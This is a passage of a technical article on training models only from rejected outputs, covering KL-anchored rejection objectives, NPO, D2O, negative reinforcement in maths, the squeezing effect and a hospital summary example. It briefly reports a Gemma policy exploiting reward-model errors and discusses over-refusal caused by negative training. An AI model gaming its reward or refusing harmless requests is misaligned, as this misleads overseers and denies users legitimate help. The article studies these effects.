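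The first part of the objective makes rejected summaries less likely, and the second keeps the policy close to its reference. The exact KL weight β is 1/Z, where Z is the share of summaries that people reject for a given input. If they reject half, β is 2, and if they reject a tenth, it is 10. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/Z with a single weight that the developer tunes, which avoids estimating Z for every input.

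This KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from the usual one in RLHF. The usual penalty is an average over summaries sampled from the new policy, so the policy can stop producing a good summary with little increase in the penalty. The penalty here is an average over summaries sampled from the reference policy, and it grows without limit as the new policy's probability of producing any of them approaches zero. This keeps the new policy close to the reference policy on summaries that people didn't reject.

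### What the KL weight does

Suppose the reference policy writes one of three summaries of the pneumonia report. It writes the one with the wrong scan date half the time, and doctors reject it. It writes a short correct summary 30% of the time and a detailed correct one 20% of the time. Leaving out constants, the objective is

(0.5β − 1) · log π(wrong date) + 0.3β · log π(short) + 0.2β · log π(detailed)

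When none of the three multipliers is negative, the best policy gives each summary a probability in proportion to its multiplier.

| KL weight β | Multipliers | Wrong date | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | No best policy | | |

With the exact weight of 2, the rejected summary disappears and the other two keep their three-to-two ratio. With a weight of 3, the anchor is too strong, so half of the fault remains.

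With a weight of 1, the multiplier for the rejected summary is negative, so the objective keeps rising as that summary's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million and lower. Training therefore never reaches a stopping point, and the policy also loses one of the good summaries. If the three probabilities come from a softmax over three adjustable scores, each gradient step changes the scores of the rejected, short and detailed summaries in proportion to −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the short summary's score rises faster than the detailed one's. By the time the scores have changed by −10, 6 and 4, the policy writes the short summary 92% of the time and the detailed one 8%. Eventually it writes only the short summary, even though nobody rejected the detailed one.

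Weights between 1 and 2 give no best policy either, but the damage can be small. At a weight of 1.5, the two good summaries in the same calculation settle at 65% and 35% instead of 60% and 40%.

### Control, stacking and language experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the objective on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. In each situation, the reference policy proposed four actions. A learned value function ranked them by estimated future reward, and the bottom two counted as rejected. Policies trained only on these rejections performed well. The method also worked on three standard mathematical test functions, where the policy had to find the lowest point.

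Abdolmaleki and colleagues then varied the KL weight from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Training on rejections alone needed a weight above 1, and without any KL term the policy could quickly collapse. On their conference poster, they instead state the requirement as at least 1. Training on acceptances alone worked about equally well at every weight. With both kinds of feedback, the best results on all tasks needed a weight above 0.5. Half of the actions were rejected in every situation, so the exact weight for rejections alone was 2. The three-summary example suggests why somewhat lower weights can also work.

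The most striking results came from a test with a simulated robot arm that stacks objects. The researchers trained a value function on all 140,000 episodes recorded during an earlier training run, then used it to mark each step in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected.

| What the policy learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
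| Accepted steps and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected steps and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted steps, rejected steps and imitation | 93 |

Adding rejections to imitation tripled the reward, while adding acceptances hardly changed it. But the policy that scored 77 also learned by imitating the recordings, which kept it close to the reference policy. The researchers had no exact reference probabilities, so they estimated the KL term from those recordings. The recordings included 100,000 episodes without accept or reject labels, many of them probably good, since the earlier run had continued until the robots stopped improving. The policy learned how to stack from the recordings and used the rejections to learn which recorded behavior to avoid. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

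The language experiment trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on 500,000 user prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences picked the bottom two for rejection. Rejections alone raised the policy's reward as long as the KL weight was high enough. Using acceptances as well was faster, but that policy was also the quickest to exploit the reward model's errors. Partway through training, it began to do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4, even though it had learned to score well with the reward model.

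A program decided what to reject in all these experiments, so they show that the objective works when the labels are consistent, but they don't test whether people's rejections are good enough.

In the control and language experiments, "rejected" also meant only that an output was in the worse half of four, so some outputs always escaped rejection, however bad they all were. The researchers kept replacing the reference policy with the improved one, so the standard rose as the policy improved. This is how a humanoid that begins by falling over can learn to walk from rejections. By contrast, a doctor who rejects every summary with a wrong scan date applies a fixed standard, which a poor policy may never meet.

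### Where rejections fail

When the standard is fixed, rejections are enough only if the reference policy already produces acceptable outputs, the rejections cover its likely faults, the outputs people don't reject are acceptable, and the anchor preserves the rest. Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

Suppose the reference policy always gets the scan date wrong and the doctors reject everything it writes. Z is then 1, so the exact KL weight is also 1, and the two parts of the objective cancel. With any higher weight, the best policy is the reference policy. The feedback is perfectly accurate, but the developer learns nothing from it about what to write, which is the original logical problem in another form.

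Rejections alone may not help much when the policy rarely writes acceptable outputs. If one summary in 1,000 is acceptable, the exact weight is about 1.001, which removes all the unacceptable summaries. With a weight of 1.1, the policy still writes unacceptable summaries 98.9% of the time. For any weight β at or above the exact weight, the unacceptable share is (βZ − 1)/(β − 1), where Z is the share before training. A doctor who corrected a few summaries would help such a policy far more than one who rejected hundreds.

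Even when the policy often writes good summaries, the doctors may never see a rare fault, such as a wrong dose in 1% of summaries. If they reject half of the policy's output for other reasons, removing that half doubles the share of everything else, so wrong doses rise to 2%. Training can also bring out faults that were too rare to notice. In the Road Runner experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the agent found a new way to lose a life after the Blocker had stopped the usual one.

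A doctor can also read a faulty summary and not reject it. Suppose the third summary in the earlier example leaves out the lung nodule instead of being detailed and correct. Nothing in the text looks wrong, so a doctor who doesn't open the hospital report lets it pass. Training with the exact weight removes the summaries with the wrong date, which raises the share of correct summaries from 30% to 60% but also raises the share that omit the nodule from 20% to 40%. The policy is better on average, but twice as many patients have a nodule that their family doctor never hears about.

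The hospital can check for this before training. If training removes exactly the rejected summaries, the new policy's error rate will equal the current error rate among the summaries nobody rejected. In this example, if the hospital compared a random sample of those summaries with the original reports, it would find that about 40% omit the nodule. The doctors could then start rejecting such summaries.

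The anchor fails in a different way, by letting rejections damage outputs that nobody reviewed. A language model uses the same parameters for every report, so if doctors often reject "six months" for 9-millimetre nodules, training may also make the phrase less likely for smaller nodules, for which it can be correct. The KL term prevents this only if the developer also computes it on reports about smaller nodules. In the stacking experiment, the anchor covered all 140,000 episodes, although the rejections came from only 40,000.

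How accurately the developer can compute the anchor also matters. With a language model's next-token probabilities, the developer can compute the KL term exactly at each position. If the developer has only a few sampled outputs from the reference policy, the anchor does little to protect good outputs missing from that sample. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list the need for an accurate KL estimate, or plenty of samples, as a limitation of their method.

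A single weight can also be too low for some inputs and too high for others. Suppose doctors reject 10% of summaries for simple cases and 90% for complicated ones. The exact weights are 10 and about 1.1. With a weight of 2, training has no stopping point for simple cases, and 80% of summaries for complicated cases are still unacceptable. Raising the weight to 10 gives training a stopping point for simple cases but leaves 89% of summaries for complicated cases unacceptable. The published experiments with four samples avoided this problem because exactly half of the samples were rejected each time. A hospital could group its reports by rejection rate and set a weight for each group.

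### When silence means approval

Treating unrejected outputs as acceptable assumes that a reviewer who saw a fault would have said so. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) turned this into a model of how people train a virtual agent. A trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ+ after an action that seems right, and with probability μ− after one that seems wrong. This gives

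P(silence, if the action is right) = (1 − ε) · μ+ + ε · μ−

P(silence, if the action is wrong) = ε · μ+ + (1 − ε) · μ−

The difference between the two is (1 − 2ε)(μ+ − μ−). As long as the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, silence is evidence of approval only when μ+ is larger than μ−. The table shows how silence changes the probability that an action is right if it was 50% beforehand and ε is 5%.

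| Trainer's habit | μ+ | μ− | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually responds only to mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Usually responds only to good actions | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Never praises, and rejects half the mistakes noticed | 1 | 0.5 | 65% |

If a trainer doesn't reject a behavior several times in a row, that is strong evidence of approval only if the trainer misses errors independently each time. A doctor who never opens the hospital report, for example, will miss the same error every time.

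Loftin and colleagues simulated a trainer with the first habit teaching an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding certain obstacles. They compared four ways of interpreting the trainer's silence.

| How the agent read silence | Steps needed | Explicit responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| As approval | 51 | 11 |
| By inferring the trainer's habit | 76 | 15 |
| As no information | 191 | 37 |
| As disapproval | Failed in most runs | Failed in most runs |

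When the agent interpreted silence correctly, a trainer who relied on rejections needed to give far fewer responses than one who responded to nearly everything (about 40) or one who mostly praised (about 51). As the agent improved, it made fewer mistakes for the trainer to reject, so more of its learning came from silence.

The simulation favoured learning from rejections. The trainer followed the model exactly and still occasionally praised good actions. The agent also knew that the right behaviour was one of 192 policies, so it never had to consider that every action might be wrong.

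Human trainers rarely chose to teach by rejection alone. In two studies, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train an animated dog to chase away rats coming from different sides of the screen. They classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions, and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones. Trainers responded to most right actions but not most wrong ones in 125 sessions, to most of both in 93, to most wrong actions but not most right ones in 6, and to most of neither in 3. Silence therefore meant disapproval more often than approval.

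Some of these volunteers came from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour is common. Paid workers recruited online responded to both correct actions and mistakes in most sessions, and they still rarely responded mostly to mistakes alone, doing so in 4 of 519 sessions. Changing the dog to a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. These trainers could choose between reward and punishment, so the results don't show what reviewers would do with only a reject button. They do show that a developer shouldn't assume silence means approval when people can also give rewards.

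An agent can try to learn what a trainer's silence means. Once praise and punishment have made the right action clear in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong actions in those situations. In the second volunteer study, agents that did this learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for agents that ignored silence. Learning what silence means is harder with rejections alone, because no praise confirms a right action. The agent would have to find one by elimination, which is feasible when a dog can move in only four directions, but not when the agent is writing a discharge summary, because there are too many possible versions to rule out.

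The meaning of silence can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which a trainer gradually praises good actions less as the agent adopts them. Early on, a missing reward suggests a mistake, but later it may mean that the trainer now expects the good behaviour. Some of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers described similar changes. One overlooked early mistakes because the dog was new to the task and punished mistakes only later. If a hospital's doctors were equally patient with a new model, their early silences would count as approval of faults they meant to reject later.

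Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) found in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that telling people how the system will interpret their silence can make their feedback worse. In their study, 26 people judged recorded moves in a version of Pac-Man and stayed silent about 30% of the time on average. Without special instructions, interpreting silence as approval helped the agent learn. But marking every recorded move as good also worked better than marking every move as bad, because the recorded games were much better than random play. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the quality of the games rather than from what people meant by their silence.

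Cederborg and colleagues then told half of the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. The agent's average score with the new feedback fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other, where an agent without a teacher scored 354. The instructions asked teachers to reject a move whenever Pac-Man could have done better, which may have led them to reject moves that were good enough. A hospital that wants silence to mean "acceptable" should therefore also tell its doctors not to reject a summary just because they could have worded it better.

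Even with clear instructions, the hospital couldn't tell a doctor who had checked a summary from one who had been called away. It could add a button for doctors to press after comparing a summary with the report and finding nothing wrong. Pressing it would count as an acceptance, so the feedback would no longer be negative-only. But the click would take almost no extra time, since the doctor has already done the slow part, which is reading the report.

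## Training language models only on rejected answers

The policies that Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained on rejections alone could quickly collapse without a KL term. Language models fail the same way under gradient ascent, the simplest method of learning from a rejected answer. It reverses the steps of ordinary training, raising the loss on an answer to make that answer less likely. Researchers have used it mainly for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data, such as private details or copyrighted text.

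In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with gradient ascent alone. The model briefly seemed to forget the data it was meant to forget, then lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

Gradient ascent on the loss for rejected answers pushes hardest against mistakes the model has already stopped making. This happens because a softmax turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If a rejected token has probability p, each step lowers its score by the learning rate times 1 − p, and 1 − p is 0.5 for a token at 50% but almost 1 for a token at one in a million. The score therefore keeps falling for as long as training continues, and because the model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, answers that nobody rejected change too.

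### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as the rejected answer becomes less likely. It starts from the DPO loss and leaves out the preferred answer. For a rejected answer l to a prompt x, this gives

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + ρ^β), where ρ = π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)

Training on this loss takes the same steps as gradient ascent, but multiplies each one by

w = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

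The multiplier can never exceed 2, and it approaches zero as the answer disappears. With β = 0.1 it takes these values:

| Rejected answer's probability, relative to the reference policy | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| A thousandth | 1 | 0.67 |
| A ten-billionth | 1 | 0.18 |
| A ten-billionth of that | 1 | 0.02 |

A ten-billionth sounds extreme, but a 100-token answer gets there when the probability of each token falls by about a fifth.

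NPO slows the damage but doesn't stop it, because the loss still falls a little whenever the rejected answer becomes less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from the original at a steady speed, while under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Late in training, going from 10,000 to 100,000 steps therefore adds only about as much distance as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

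They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers for each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns all the answers, then has to forget some authors and remember the rest. When it had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on correct answers about the other authors passed the test for forgetting and kept most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the correct answers, the same combination could make a model forget 90% of the authors.

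The best version of NPO also learned from good answers. The benchmark's goal is easier to meet than a hospital's. After training, the model gave fluent but false answers about the authors it was trained to forget, which counts as success in unlearning. A family doctor would have no use for a policy that replaced one wrong scan date with another.

### Comparing rejected answers with the model's own

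Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, gave the policy something to hold on to. They had noticed that in a popular dataset of human preferences, many of the preferred answers were themselves toxic. They therefore threw the preferred answers away and kept the others. In place of each preferred answer, their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), uses K answers that the model wrote itself:

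loss = −log σ( β · [average of log(π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)) over the K answers] − α · log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)] )

The published formula allows a different reference policy in each term, but in the experiments both were the original model.

Suppose α and β are both 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 20. If the log-probabilities of the model's own answers also fall by 20, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at its initial value of 0.69. If they don't change, the loss drops to 0.13. Making every answer less likely therefore doesn't reduce the loss. Because the loss averages over K answers, one bad answer among them does little harm.

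Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 prompts, each paired with one rejected answer and 11 answers generated by Alpaca itself. Reward models scored the trained model's answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers with the original model's, and ties did not count as wins.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
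| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent on rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO on the original human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on 23 times as many human labels | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| DPO with the model's own answers as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D2O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D2O without instructions for writing them | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

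D2O produced the least harmful model, and two people who rated answers to 200 prompts also judged it the least harmful. But D2O made the model less helpful. Ordinary DPO, using the same rejected answers and the model's own answers, hardly changed its helpfulness.

The last two rows are the most informative. Without the model's own answers, the D2O loss equals the NPO loss up to a constant factor, and training with it removed much less harm. Even the full method did almost nothing unless the researchers gave the model instructions, some of them moral, when it wrote its own answers. The annotators supplied only rejections, but the instructions described what a good answer was like, much as the principles do in Constitutional AI.

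In this experiment, a "rejected" answer was the worse of two, so some rejected answers may have been acceptable. The experiment is still closer to learning from people's rejections than the better-known results in mathematics, which used no human rejections.

### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 maths problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and a verifier marked each final answer right or wrong. In negative sample reinforcement, the model learned only from the wrong attempts. Other runs used only the right attempts, or both kinds. One method that used both was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the others at the same problem.

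The table gives the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH contains problems like those used in training, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Learned from | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
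| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong attempts alone produced nearly all of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. It also kept the model's answers varied, whereas training on right attempts alone made the model repeat a few solutions and lose others. With 256 attempts per problem, training on wrong attempts beat GRPO on the AIME by only one problem out of 30.

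With Qwen3-4B, the result was closer still. On MATH, the model trained on wrong attempts solved 94.0% of problems in one attempt and 98.0% in 64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. But Qwen3-4B scored 94.5% and 97.8% with no further training when its "thinking" mode, which the researchers had switched off, was on. So penalising mistakes seems to have recovered an ability the model already had. On MATH, the first model also solved no more problems in 256 attempts after training than before.

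In these experiments, a verifier, not a person, rejected wrong answers by comparing them with the right ones, so somebody had to know the solution to every problem beforehand. The verifier checked 60,000 attempts in each pass through the problems. Having people do this would cost about $40,000 per pass at the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated. The verifier could have accepted right answers just as reliably, but the researchers deliberately ignored those labels. The study therefore measures how much a model can learn from plentiful, accurate rejections, but doesn't test a case in which people can provide only rejections.

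### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by following the scores of individual tokens. Suppose the policy writes a wrong token that had a probability of p. Leaving out the learning rate, their method changes the scores by

−p · (1 − p) for the wrong token, and +p · q for any other token with a probability of q

Here is one large step when the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and the alternatives have 0.4 and 0.1:

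| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | 50% | −0.25 | 39.6% |
| Likely alternative | 40% | +0.20 | 49.7% |
| Unlikely alternative | 10% | +0.05 | 10.7% |

When training lowers the probability of a rejected token, nearly all the lost probability goes to the alternative the model already favoured. This helps if the model's second choice is usually right. If a less likely alternative is right, this step hardly helps, but the model will now write its wrong second choice more often, and the verifier will reject that too. The right token can become the most likely one by elimination, provided the model keeps sampling and the verifier keeps checking.

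The formula also explains why the method can run for a while without a KL penalty. Once the policy stops making a mistake, it no longer receives a penalty for it. But Zhu and colleagues found that performance fell noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong attempts alone. Adding the right attempts at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise concludes that training needs both wrong answers, which encourage exploration, and right ones, which sharpen correct reasoning.

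### Penalising answers the model would never write

The results are much worse when the rejected answers don't come from the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect", in which penalising an unlikely answer shifts probability onto the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is good.

With a fixed set of rejected answers, the policy takes the full step of gradient ascent however rarely it would write them. The wrong token's score falls by 1 − p, and every other token's score rises by its own probability, q. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of only 0.1%:

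| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | 0.1% | −0.999 | 0.02% |
| Favourite | 60% | +0.6 | 68.0% |
| Second choice | 30% | +0.3 | 25.2% |
| Third choice | 9.9% | +0.099 | 6.8% |

The training step penalised a rejected token that already had almost no probability, yet the most likely token's probability rose by eight percentage points. That gain came from the second and third most likely tokens, which had not been rejected. Their logits also rose, but less than the top token's, so their probabilities fell. Repeating the step would eventually concentrate nearly all the probability on the top token.

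Ren and Sutherland proved that when training lowers the probability of one class in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely of the other classes always gains probability. They then looked for this effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on existing preference pairs. All the kinds of answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected answers, and even the preferred answers themselves. Meanwhile, the average log-probability of the models' most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63. This may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases after too much DPO.

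As a remedy, they trained the model to imitate both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO penalized them. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained with the usual procedure, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

On-policy sampling reduces the problem without this extra stage. A policy that gives a token a probability of 0.1% writes it about once in 1,000 chances, so the full penalty rarely applies. The extra p in Zhu and colleagues' formula is this chance of writing the token. If the most likely token is wrong, the policy writes it often, and the verifier soon rejects it. With a fixed dataset, that token may never appear among the rejected answers, in which case it is never penalised.

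Delay is a serious disadvantage of human feedback here. A verifier can reject an answer within seconds, while the policy is still likely to write it. The weekly batches of human labels that Lambert describes would penalise some mistakes the policy has already stopped making, which shifts probability towards whatever it now prefers. A developer could recompute each rejected answer's probability when the batch arrives and drop those that have become very unlikely. NPO also gives some protection, because it pushes an answer down less as its probability falls relative to the reference policy. However, an answer that was already unlikely under the reference policy still gets the full push at the start.

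### When a check can reject but not approve

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, late 2026) tested training on rejected answers in a setting where rejections are more reliable than approvals. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. On one set of programming problems, 65% of the programs that passed the public tests before training were wrong, and GRPO would reward all of them.

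Their method, NOPO, applies the NPO loss only to failed answers and weights it by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. If two of eight attempts pass, the penalty on each of the other six has a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Xu, He and colleagues reason that when every attempt fails, the rejections don't indicate where the probability should go, and the policy may shift to new kinds of failure.

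They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on code, logic and maths, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. Averaged over five benchmarks, the smaller model solved 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For the larger model, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO beat GRPO in nine of the ten comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives right answers a small weight, beat it in seven, so the benefit of emphasising rejections extends beyond mathematics.

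The acceptances here were often false, so these gains don't show that a model learns more from rejections than from acceptances of the same quality. NOPO also requires the number of attempts that passed, even though it doesn't train the model to imitate them. Like Zhu and colleagues, the researchers used only Qwen models, which reason unusually well before this kind of training. A model with worse second choices might gain less.

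For the maths problems, the model checked its own answers for errors. At least 95% of its rejections were right, but they were not much use because it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. NOPO improved results on these problems by about two points, and GRPO did slightly better than NOPO for the larger model.

### Near misses teach more

Rejected answers are more useful for training when they contain mistakes the policy might actually make. For example, a discharge summary that is correct except for the scan date is useful to reject, while a blank one provides little training signal.

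Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B to imitate correct answers to school science questions and another to imitate wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Neither copy undergoes gradient ascent, so neither collapses, but it is hard to generate text with the combination.

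The copy trained on 6,615 correct answers got 66% of the test questions right, up from 60% before training. Subtracting the copy trained on wrong answers raised this to 81%. Most of the improvement came early, and increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. These wrong answers were other options from the same question, such as "salt water" when the question asked which substance is a compound. With unrelated text instead, such as "is playing the piano", accuracy reached only about 70%.

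A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned most of the answers before this training. Some of the gain may instead come from the second copy learning how exam writers phrase wrong options, since the training and test questions came from the same exam collection.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested the idea on written maths solutions. They trained one model to produce solutions that read well but end in the wrong answer, then used these as the rejected responses in DPO pairs. The preferred responses were correct solutions from the model being trained with DPO. All the models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives their average scores on seven benchmarks.

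| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong solutions | Plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

The plausible wrong solutions helped only slightly, but the ordinary ones made every model worse. The squeezing effect may partly explain this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from good ones. But the experiment comparing plausible and ordinary solutions paired each wrong solution with a correct one, so it doesn't show that plausible mistakes are enough by themselves.

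Near misses are also the hardest mistakes to label. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, avoided labelling altogether. They took a known good answer to each prompt, had the model write dozens more, and treated those least similar to the good one as rejected. Using 16 rejected answers per prompt instead of one raised the win rate on Anthropic's conversations from 82.3% to 85.5%. They discarded the most similar answers because some were probably good too. With discharge summaries, that filter would discard a summary that differed from the correct one only in saying "six months" instead of "three months". A doctor could reject that summary, which would let the policy train on the mistake.

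### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that rejections work well because no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another. That depends on who is asking, what they know and what they plan to do with the answer. These factors also affect one another. For example, the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise, which also determines what counts as clear. According to Cheng, a model trained on preferences therefore learns shortcuts such as agreeing with the user.

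Cheng argues that prohibitions are different. An answer either contradicts itself or it doesn't, and a false statement is false for every reader. Each prohibition can be checked separately, and adding one never permits an answer that was already forbidden. A developer could therefore, in principle, list them all, and each addition would narrow the range of permitted answers until nearly everything left was acceptable. Cheng borrows from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirmations can prove it.

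Popper's asymmetry holds for Xu, He and colleagues' programs, because one failed test proves that a program has a fault, while passing several doesn't prove it has none. This makes a rejection more certain than an approval, but it doesn't imply that the list of faults is short or that avoiding them all produces a good answer.

Many faults, like preferences, depend on context. "Repeat scan in six months" is wrong for the patient with pneumonia but could be right for another patient. Cheng lists revealing private information as a prohibition, but a discharge summary is meant to give a family doctor private information. Leaving out the nodule is a fault because the nodule matters to this patient's care, while leaving out a normal blood test may be good editing. A general rule such as "do not omit anything important" fits on a short list, but applying it takes the same judgement as deciding which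 summary is better.

Prohibitions can also conflict. A hospital might forbid summaries that are longer than half a page or that leave out an abnormal finding. If a patient has 20 abnormal findings, it may be impossible to satisfy both rules. The doctors would then have to express a preference about which rule matters more.

Narrowing the range of answers doesn't guarantee good ones either. A model that replies "I can't help with that" avoids falsehoods, privacy violations and contradictions, but developers call this over-refusal when the request was harmless. Training on rejected answers can encourage over-refusal, because it also makes similar answers less likely. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, this happened to rephrased versions of a rejected answer even though the model had never trained on them. The effect is useful when the rephrased answer is also harmful, but a question about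 killing a computer process can resemble one about killing a person, so the model may refuse both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses Ren and Sutherland's framework to study over-refusal by examining how training on one prompt changes the first token of the reply to another. A developer could add "do not refuse harmless requests" to the prohibitions, but someone would still have to specify which requests are harmless.

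The experiments that Cheng cites also relied on more than prohibitions. Zhu and colleagues used a verifier that had the correct answer to every problem. Duan and colleagues' method needed moral instructions, and negative preference optimization (NPO) worked best when correct answers were also used. Cheng describes Constitutional AI as mainly negative, but it too used preference labels.

Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to write as prohibitions, and proposes using rejections for safety, accuracy and consistency and preferences for the rest. One of Duan and colleagues' results fits this division well. When they added good answers checked by GPT-4o to the training data for another model, Phi-3-mini, its harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

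The hospital could divide the work in the same way. Its doctors would reject summaries with wrong dates or doses, and compare acceptable ones to teach the policy how much detail a family doctor wants. Omissions would need both kinds of feedback. A doctor can reject a summary that leaves out the nodule, but the policy also has to learn which findings it may leave out, and it can't learn that from rejected omissions alone.
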